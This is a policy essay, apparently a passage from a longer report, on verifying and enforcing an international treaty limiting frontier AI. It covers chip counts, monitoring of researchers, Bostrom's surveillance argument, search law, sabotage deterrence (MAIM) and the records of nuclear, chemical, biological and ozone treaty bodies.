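An outside government can check purchases of Nvidia chips against American and Taiwanese records, but most records about Chinese chips are in China. This matters more now that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million H100-equivalents to Chinese customers, so if outsiders undercounted these by 10%, they would miss about 110,000.

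China would have an even larger problem with American chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, or at least 14 million H100-equivalents. A 1% error in that count would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than the shortfall in China that would worry Washington.

Future production would be easier to control than past sales. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that for the next few years no state will be able to make frontier AI chips in secret, because the factories are too large and complex. If the chips needed for a violation became simpler, a secret factory would be more plausible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

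New chips missing from the registry would also be a bigger problem than old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a trend in which the computing that chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site with the newest chips could do about four times as much computing as one with today's chips, without looking any larger from space.

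### How sure a state would need to be

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a hidden cluster had there been one. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 10% chance that China has hidden a large cluster. If an American search would find such a cluster 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

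Whether 2% is low enough depends on what the government fears. If the worst it fears is a rival gaining a few months' commercial advantage, it could easily accept 2%, and perhaps 8%. A government that believes a single violation could lead to human extinction would find either number alarming. It could ask for more intrusive searches, or for a limit so low that even a successful cheat would remain years away from anything dangerous.

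## Monitoring researchers and the public

Some proposals restrict AI research as well as chips, because better algorithms could eventually make it possible to do dangerous work on small, unmonitored clusters. Enforcing limits on research means monitoring people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has gone furthest, asking whether states might one day need to monitor everyone.

### Why hardware limits may not be enough

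*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 running at 40% utilisation performs 10²¹ FLOP in less than two days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

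Testing whether an idea works at scale takes more compute than a small experiment, and engineers report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then disappoint in large models. A secret group would probably want more chips at some point, which would make it easier to find. But researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute slows AI research, so nobody can say how far a small group could get.

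Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI other than today's large neural networks. If one of these succeeded with far fewer chips, hardware controls would hardly affect it.

### What the MIRI draft would restrict

The draft divides sensitive research into two classes. States would monitor "controlled" research and open it to review by the treaty's technical body. They would have to prevent "banned" research, and nobody could fund it, teach it, publish it or supply tools for it. The technical body could move the boundary between the classes as the science changed.

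The number of people affected depends on whom the states decide to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring 5,000 people would resemble the vetting of nuclear workers, while monitoring tens of millions would be mass surveillance.

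To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in selected organisations. A fairly benign precedent for tracking employment is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. MIRI similarly proposes funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make it more expensive for other states to recruit them.

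Under its harsher measures, the ban would apply abroad, so anyone who moved to a country outside the treaty to continue banned work would risk arrest. States would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries.

Scher expects a criminal ban to reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, an algorithmic gain that now takes a year would take ten years at 10% and a century at 1%. The actual delays would probably be shorter, because the people who continued might be unusually able or have government support. Even so, a ban could delay progress considerably without catching everyone.

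Research bans have a mixed record. Under the American "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates free speech. American agencies also tried and failed to suppress strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. AI algorithms seem closer to encryption methods, which anyone with a computer can use, than to bomb designs, which also require uranium or plutonium.

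### Checking a research ban

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms. The table gives the main ones that involve people or their work.

| Method | How it would work | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Confidential channels, rewards and asylum | Ready now, minimally invasive and among the best ways to find covert projects |
| Intelligence gathering | Intercepted messages, financial records and informants | Also among the best, although AI research leaves fewer traces than a weapons programme |
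| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials | Straightforward to start |
| International search warrants | Inspectors search buildings, files and computers | Useful because research leaves records, but needs protection against both lax policing and foreign overreach |
| Lie detectors | Tests during interviews | Not proven reliable, but a weak signal could prompt a closer look |
| Sting operations | Undercover officers offer illegal work or chips | Lowest priority among the methods for covert projects |
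| AI review of code | Software screens a company's code and reports suspected violations | Among the best for declared organisations, if inspectors can confirm that it sees everything and resists tricks |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full-time inside a company | High priority, with a precedent at American nuclear plants since 1978 |
| Monitoring software | Programs record activity on work devices | Common in companies, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new |
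| Registration of research plans | Researchers submit projects in advance | Mainly prevents accidental violations |
| Records on request | Companies keep notes and logs for inspectors | Easier to accept than auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Signed statements | Several employees declare that no banned work is under way | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary |
| Secure workplaces | Researchers work without personal devices | For cases where monitoring software is not enough |
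| Review of training methods | Inspectors check declared training runs for new algorithms | Especially valuable, because a covert group would want large clusters to scale up its ideas |

Most of the others concern chip design and manufacture, training data, or the spread of AI models that can themselves do research.

Rewards for whistleblowers have worked well in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI regime couldn't fund rewards the same way, because a government that runs a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine. The other states would have to fund them.

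Few researchers will reveal a secret project in an interview if an official from the state running it is in the room. This could happen under the proposals from both Scher and the draft treaty, which suggest that a researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.

All these methods become less useful once AI models can do most of the research. A covert project would then need few people, and perhaps none who might reveal it. Scher concludes that such a project would need only compute. Monitoring AI models raises fewer objections than monitoring scientists, but it can still involve monitoring the public. To detect banned research, Scher would have software classify the prompts and answers of every AI model capable of doing such research. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless conversations, it would produce 100,000 false alarms per billion, and a person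 might read any of those conversations.

### Bostrom's case for watching everybody

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if an ordinary person could cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

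His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
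- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

The best-known illustration is "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which anyone could make an atomic bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made real atomic bombs possible. Those bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

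In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear bombs, Szilard could ask other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close physics departments, but some of the banned students would work out the reason. It could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, cities empty out and the authorities use informants, house raids and summary executions to keep people from making bombs.

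He then describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might prevent this. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer, or send the police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them.

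He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a level the cost might fall to, not an estimate for a working system today. He adds that savings on ordinary crime could plausibly exceed the cost.

The argument for such a system runs as follows:

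1. Technological development may give individuals a cheap way to cause mass destruction.
2. Some people would use it whatever the punishment.
3. Nobody could reliably contain the knowledge or the materials.
4. Governments would therefore need to watch everyone closely enough to intercept an attack.
5. One state that refused would endanger all the others, so some global authority would have to make every state comply.
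6. A surveillance system takes years to build, but the warning might come only days in advance.
7. Therefore, there is a reason to build strong preventive policing and global governance before anyone discovers the technology.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, and says that he leaves out almost all the arguments against them. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

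### Where the argument is weakest

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against the sudden discovery that Bostrom fears, which would not have to follow an existing trend.

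Hanson also warns that extreme cases lead to bad policy. For each unlikely disaster that more government could prevent, somebody can imagine one that more government would cause. He therefore objects to Bostrom's decision to say so little about the downsides.

It is hard to dispute that some people cannot be deterred. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. But a researcher who broke a ban on frontier AI work would probably want money or fame, or would believe that the work was safe. The threat of prison works much better on such people than on somebody who wants to destroy a city with an easily made nuclear weapon.

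The claim about materials also doesn't yet hold for frontier AI. Glass and batteries are easy to get, whereas large clusters of AI chips are expensive and very few factories make the chips. The argument would apply to AI only if someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model on an ordinary computer.

Surveillance would have to pick out the few dangerous people. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,200 plotters in a population of 8.2 billion, that means 820,000 innocent prisoners. To achieve this ratio, a system that interprets everybody's behaviour all day would have to catch every plotter and wrongly select only one innocent person in 10,000, which is a very demanding standard.

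The economist Bryan Caplan raises a different objection to calls for a global authority. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter excerpted by Econlib (2008), he warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

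Past totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. In an earlier extract from the chapter, published by Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese life become relatively normal after Mao's. A world state with total surveillance might be much harder to reform, because it would have no freer neighbours. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by such a state could not leave it.

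One way to weigh these dangers is to let *d* be the amount by which surveillance lowers the chance of devastation, *t* the amount by which it raises the chance of lasting totalitarian rule, and *k* how many times worse the second outcome would be. Leaving everyday costs aside, surveillance is worthwhile only if:

***d* > *k* × *t***

If surveillance lowered the chance of devastation by eight percentage points and raised that of totalitarian rule by five, it would be worthwhile only if totalitarian rule were less than 1.6 times as bad as devastation (*k* < 1.6). Civilisation could probably recover from the death of 15% of its people, and a thousand years of tyranny might well be more than 1.6 times as bad, in which case surveillance would not be worthwhile on these invented numbers. If the disaster were human extinction, *k* would probably be much lower, and surveillance could be worthwhile.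 Bostrom's argument is therefore weakest for the milder disasters that his definition of devastation includes.

A crisis is a bad time to design a surveillance system. Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but he recognises that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that any later government could switch on. He argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. That is possible, but only if a frightened government would keep the safeguards it inherited.

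*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Bostrom of offering a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter correctly replied that he does discuss the dangers of surveillance and global governance, but acknowledging those dangers doesn't show how to control them.

### How governments could abuse research monitoring

An oversight regime can be dangerous even without freedom tags (wearable surveillance devices). Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The methods he recommends most would create lists of researchers, records of their work and networks of informants.

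An authoritarian government could use a research ban against dissidents, because the technical details would be secret, few judges could assess them, and the definition of banned work would keep changing. The government could charge a scientist who had criticised it, and nobody outside the case could examine the charge.

Democracies have also misused surveillance. In 1963 the US attorney general approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. because of suspected communist influence. A Senate committee reported in 1976 that the FBI had gone on to collect material about his private life and use it to try to discredit him.

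Mission creep can happen without malice. In 2008 an English local council followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived near a particular school, using powers under a law better known for fighting terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful. Software that scans research code for treaty violations could just as easily search for tax fraud or trade secrets, and officials would have plausible reasons to request such searches.

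A state could also use the monitoring body to spy. *The Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN agency's knowledge. The MIRI draft carries the same risk because American and Chinese personnel would conduct the interviews and audit the companies, and daily access to a laboratory would give an auditor a good opportunity to spy on it.

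Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty, but argue that the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power if somebody built a superintelligence and could control it. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects controllable superintelligence soon, but Scher and colleagues mainly want a halt because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near will think the treaty creates a present risk to liberty to protect against a speculative one.

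### Privacy and search law

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, home or correspondence, so surveillance can violate the covenant even if a state's own law permits it. The UN committee that oversees the covenant expects any interference to be reasonable and proportionate. Recording everyone all day would almost certainly fail that standard, though placing auditors in a few AI companies could meet it.

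States may suspend Article 17 of the covenant during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and the covenant's committee cannot compel a government to obey. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and requires "probable cause" (good grounds to expect evidence of a crime) for a warrant. A treaty can't override these protections. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement displace the Bill of Rights.

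The protection is weaker in closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, where the court allows some inspections without a warrant. Congress might try to add large AI data centres to these industries. A researcher's home gets much stronger protection. In 2018 the court also ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a suspect's phone company. Freedom tags would collect far more data than that about people not suspected of a crime.

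Chemical weapons inspections offer a practical model. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention works in stages:

1. The government asks the owner for consent, and if the owner agrees, it needs no warrant.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It has to show that the inspection follows the treaty's rules, but it doesn't need evidence of a crime.
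3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

An AI treaty could use the same procedure, though the last stage would be difficult because the evidence might come from a foreign spy agency that refuses to show it to an American judge. A satellite image that is right 2% of the time wouldn't establish probable cause either. The Fifth Amendment would limit interviews, since it lets people refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Prosecutors could compel answers by granting immunity, but that would make a conviction much harder.

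The convention gives inspected states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, as Scher notes, but US law lets the president deny one that may threaten national security. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how a conflict between the convention and US law would end.

### What safeguards can do

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
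| Software that shows people only suspected violations | Inspectors reading everything | False alarms, evasion, and who decides what the software looks for |
| Warrants from an international judge | Searches without evidence | Delay, secret evidence, and political influence over the judge's appointment |
| Approval by several independent parties | One party spying alone | Collusion between the parties, or a veto on a justified search |
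| Narrow powers that expire | Mission creep | Routine renewal and emergency extensions |
| Strict confidentiality | Leaks of private and commercial information | Officials hiding their own mistakes |

Some of these safeguards conflict. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the intelligence services' "third party rule", which forbids an agency from passing on information without permission from the agency that supplied it. The rule protects secrets, but they acknowledge that it can also keep information from oversight bodies. An independent court or inspector general would need an exemption to see the files, and the power to punish officials who misused them.

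Bostrom hopes that "structured transparency" could help. Several parties would have to approve access, and each official would see only the information needed for the decision. He also imagines sending an anonymous video to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would see it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. That threshold may be too low. If each citizen independently had a 10% chance of finding a harmless video suspicious, the panel would pass it on about 55% of the time. At 5%, the figure falls to about 3%, so the protection depends heavily on how suspicious people are.

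Bostrom acknowledges that even an honestly run monitoring system could inspire copies that lack democratic safeguards. This would be a serious drawback for a treaty. If Western states developed software to detect forbidden research, a dictatorship could adapt it to detect banned political activity.

### From chips to everyone

| What the regime monitors | People directly affected | What would push it further |
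|---|---|---|
| Chips | Operators of large data centres | Better algorithms that make compute limits less effective |
| Firms | Thousands of technical staff, mainly at work | Staff who leave and continue research in small groups |
| Researchers | Tens of thousands, partly in their private lives | Dangerous training or automated research on consumer computers |
| Everyone | About 8 billion | – |

Technology is one pressure toward surveillance, and a disaster could add another by making the public demand it. Bostrom thinks societies could also drift into surveillance because each new kind of monitoring is convenient. A regime might expand even if its inspectors kept finding no violations, because they wanted to be sure they hadn't missed any.

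Supporters of research restrictions think they would prevent consumer computers from ever becoming dangerous enough to need the monitoring in the last row. But if the restrictions only slowed research, states would eventually have to decide whether to monitor those computers anyway, with a monitoring system already in place. A treaty should therefore specify in advance which people inspectors may monitor, and require every national legislature to vote again before the regime covers a larger group.

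## Responding to violations, and why such bodies are often weak

To stop an illegal training run after detecting it, somebody has to ask the suspected state for an explanation, check the answer, decide whether the state broke the rules, and then impose a penalty. Existing arms-control bodies are usually good at checking but tend to fail at the last two steps, which depend on governments.

### From suspicion to penalty

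Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects another of a violation must notify that state and the Executive Council. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the dispute continues, the Council can ask the treaty's technical body for more evidence or approve a challenge inspection. The table compares this procedure with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA.

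| Step | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Answer due within 5 days | Answer due within 10 days | The agency asks, usually with no fixed deadline |
| Short-notice inspection | Needs the approval of both Council members | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council object within 12 hours | The agency can request a special inspection, and its board can demand that the state comply |
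| Finding | Both Council members must agree | Two-thirds of the executive council | Majority of the 35-member board |
| Penalty | The Council can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force | Member states can suspend the violator's rights and recommend sanctions, or refer it to the UN | The board can withdraw assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council |

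The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. The convention lets an inspection proceed unless at least 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it, whereas the draft lets either of two members stop it, even if that member is the suspect. The treaty could instead let an inspection proceed unless both members object. That would change only a few words of the text, but it would be a large concession from both governments.

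The IAEA's procedure stalls later, at the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. When the Council met on Iran in October 2026, it adopted its agenda by 11 votes, with Russia and China against, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Vetoes don't apply to procedural votes like this one, but the same two votes would have defeated a resolution imposing sanctions. The United States and China are permanent members, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI treaty.

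Disputes over evidence can also block a response to a violation, and inspectors' findings can fail to prevent a war. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States relied on its own intelligence, which was wrong, and invaded that month. An AI case would probably be harder to judge, because a state could admit that a data centre exists but claim that it only runs a chatbot.

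The procedure is also too slow to be likely to interrupt a small training run. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's training limit in three days, before its owner had to answer the first inquiry. The procedure has a fair chance of interrupting a very large run, since the same cluster would need nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What the other states could do

Proposals for AI mostly rely on four kinds of response.

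| Response | Who has to act | What it can achieve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of chip supply | The few states that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Keeps the violator's computing power from growing | The violator keeps its existing chips, or makes its own |
| Economic sanctions | The violator's main trading partners | Makes continuing more expensive | Slow, and some partners keep trading |
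| Cyber operations | One capable state | Delays a project, perhaps without casualties | The operator repairs the damage and restores its files |
| Targeted force | One capable state | Destroys chips at known sites | Misses hidden chips and copied weights, and may start a war |

Sanctions can work, but more slowly than AI develops. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran did not agree to the main limits until July 2015. In that time, a violator with 10,000 H100s could complete about eleven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threat of sanctions may still deter a government that is deciding whether to cheat.

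As a last resort, Article XII of the MIRI draft would let a single member take "Protective Actions", such as sabotage or military strikes, if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. The Executive Council reviews these actions only afterwards, so a veto can't stop an attack, even though it can block the inspection that might have shown the suspicion to be false. This makes attacking easier than inspecting, which is the wrong way round. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can keep a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but a treaty can at least make inspection the easier option.

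The other members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation or retaliate. It is hard to imagine China or the United States keeping this promise after the other's missile hit one of its data centres. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this ever allows self-defence before an attack has begun, and a training run is very different from an ordinary armed attack. States that never joined the treaty would keep all their rights under the Charter.

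### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

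1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could destroy them.
2. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage such a project than let it succeed.
3. They can do so, because frontier AI needs large data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories that are easy to penetrate.
4. They would begin with covert interference and escalate, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and physical strikes.
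5. A state that expects this has little reason to start the project.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas the threat of sabotage is meant to stop an AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore rejects the objection that a saboteur might be hard to identify, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it never learns who was responsible.

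Critics doubt that states could agree on what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable but AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. Nobody has taken down the US power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on it would bring a military response.

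The comparison with the grid is limited because everyone notices a blackout, whereas a rival would struggle to tell from outside whether people or AI models were doing the research in a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* examines this difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to provide some of the information and the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it, but would need the threat to get the inspections.

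Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected just 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a cluster of 10,000 H100s at the start of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would take about five weeks longer. In the exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China slowed each other's projects but never halted them, though the sample was small.

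Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. A state that gives up its project loses the project, which is about all that sabotage would cost it. Let *V* be the value of success, *C* the cost of the project, *q* the probability that sabotage stops it, and *D* any further punishment that comes with the sabotage. Ignoring other risks, a state that cares only about the expected result will continue if:

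**(1 − *q*) × *V* > *C* + *q* × *D***

Suppose the project costs $100 billion, sabotage works 90% of the time, and there is no further punishment. The state should continue if it values success at more than $1 trillion. A government that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance would value it far more. To deter such a government, rivals would have to make *D* very large, which means threatening much more than its data centres.

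Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, it might choose slower and safer methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race.

The danger of escalation remains. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal. They are partly right, since frightened states may attack anyway. But their plan also asks states not to harden AI projects in ways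 that rivals could see as escalation, and a government that agreed would give up a defence.

Two analyses from RAND, an American research organisation, take the opposite approach to vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from starting a conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Either approach seems safer than preparing to attack, though resilience would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that its developer couldn't control.

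MIRI would keep deterrence but set the threshold earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to detect than automated research. States would then need to agree on limits and a way to verify them, and these make up most of a treaty.

### The nuclear inspectorate

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and carries out inspections. It has roughly 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, including more than €150 million for verification. According to Yeni Şafak, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025. That averages about ten days per facility, or about 38 inspectors in the field each day.

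Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked material that states had declared. Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly. The agency learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

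In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the agency had demanded the inspection, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

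Iran shows how force can end verification. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked that morning, and the visit never took place. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. When the war began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

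The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. Iran suspended cooperation and accused the agency of helping the attackers, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, "vigorously" rejected the accusation (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred from US-bombed*). A September 2025 agreement to restart inspections was largely not carried out. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

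By November 2026 inspectors could visit the Bushehr power plant but no other key site. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports an Iranian deputy foreign minister as saying that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. The agency can't say where the enriched uranium is. Libnanews notes that this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium.

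The strikes may have set back Iran's programme, so they did not necessarily fail in their aim. But they left the world knowing less about the most dangerous material. An attack on data centres could also leave outsiders knowing less, since the owner would have strong reasons to hide the surviving chips and expel the inspectors.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €80 million. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This success depended on those members' willingness to declare and destroy their weapons.

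Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation had removed by June 2014. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate.

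In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, so Russia's veto could no longer prevent such findings. In 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and the next year the members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024.

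The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, only a support unit of about four people. A state can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. States spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats. Since then members have relied mainly on reports they submit voluntarily.

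A ban without inspectors can still strengthen a norm, and hardly any government today claims a right to biological weapons. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades. An AI treaty modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention would therefore offer little protection against a large state that wanted to cheat.

### The ozone treaty and the average treaty

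The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of success. Every UN member has joined, states have eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Several features of the Montreal Protocol would suit an AI treaty. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so staying out is costly. A fund has paid poorer states more than $4 billion to help them comply. Members can also tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could block a lower compute threshold.

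The Montreal Protocol even survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. However, scientists found this violation by measuring air at distant monitoring stations, and an AI training run leaves no comparable trace. The chemical industry also had substitutes to sell, and governments did not expect CFCs to give them a military advantage.

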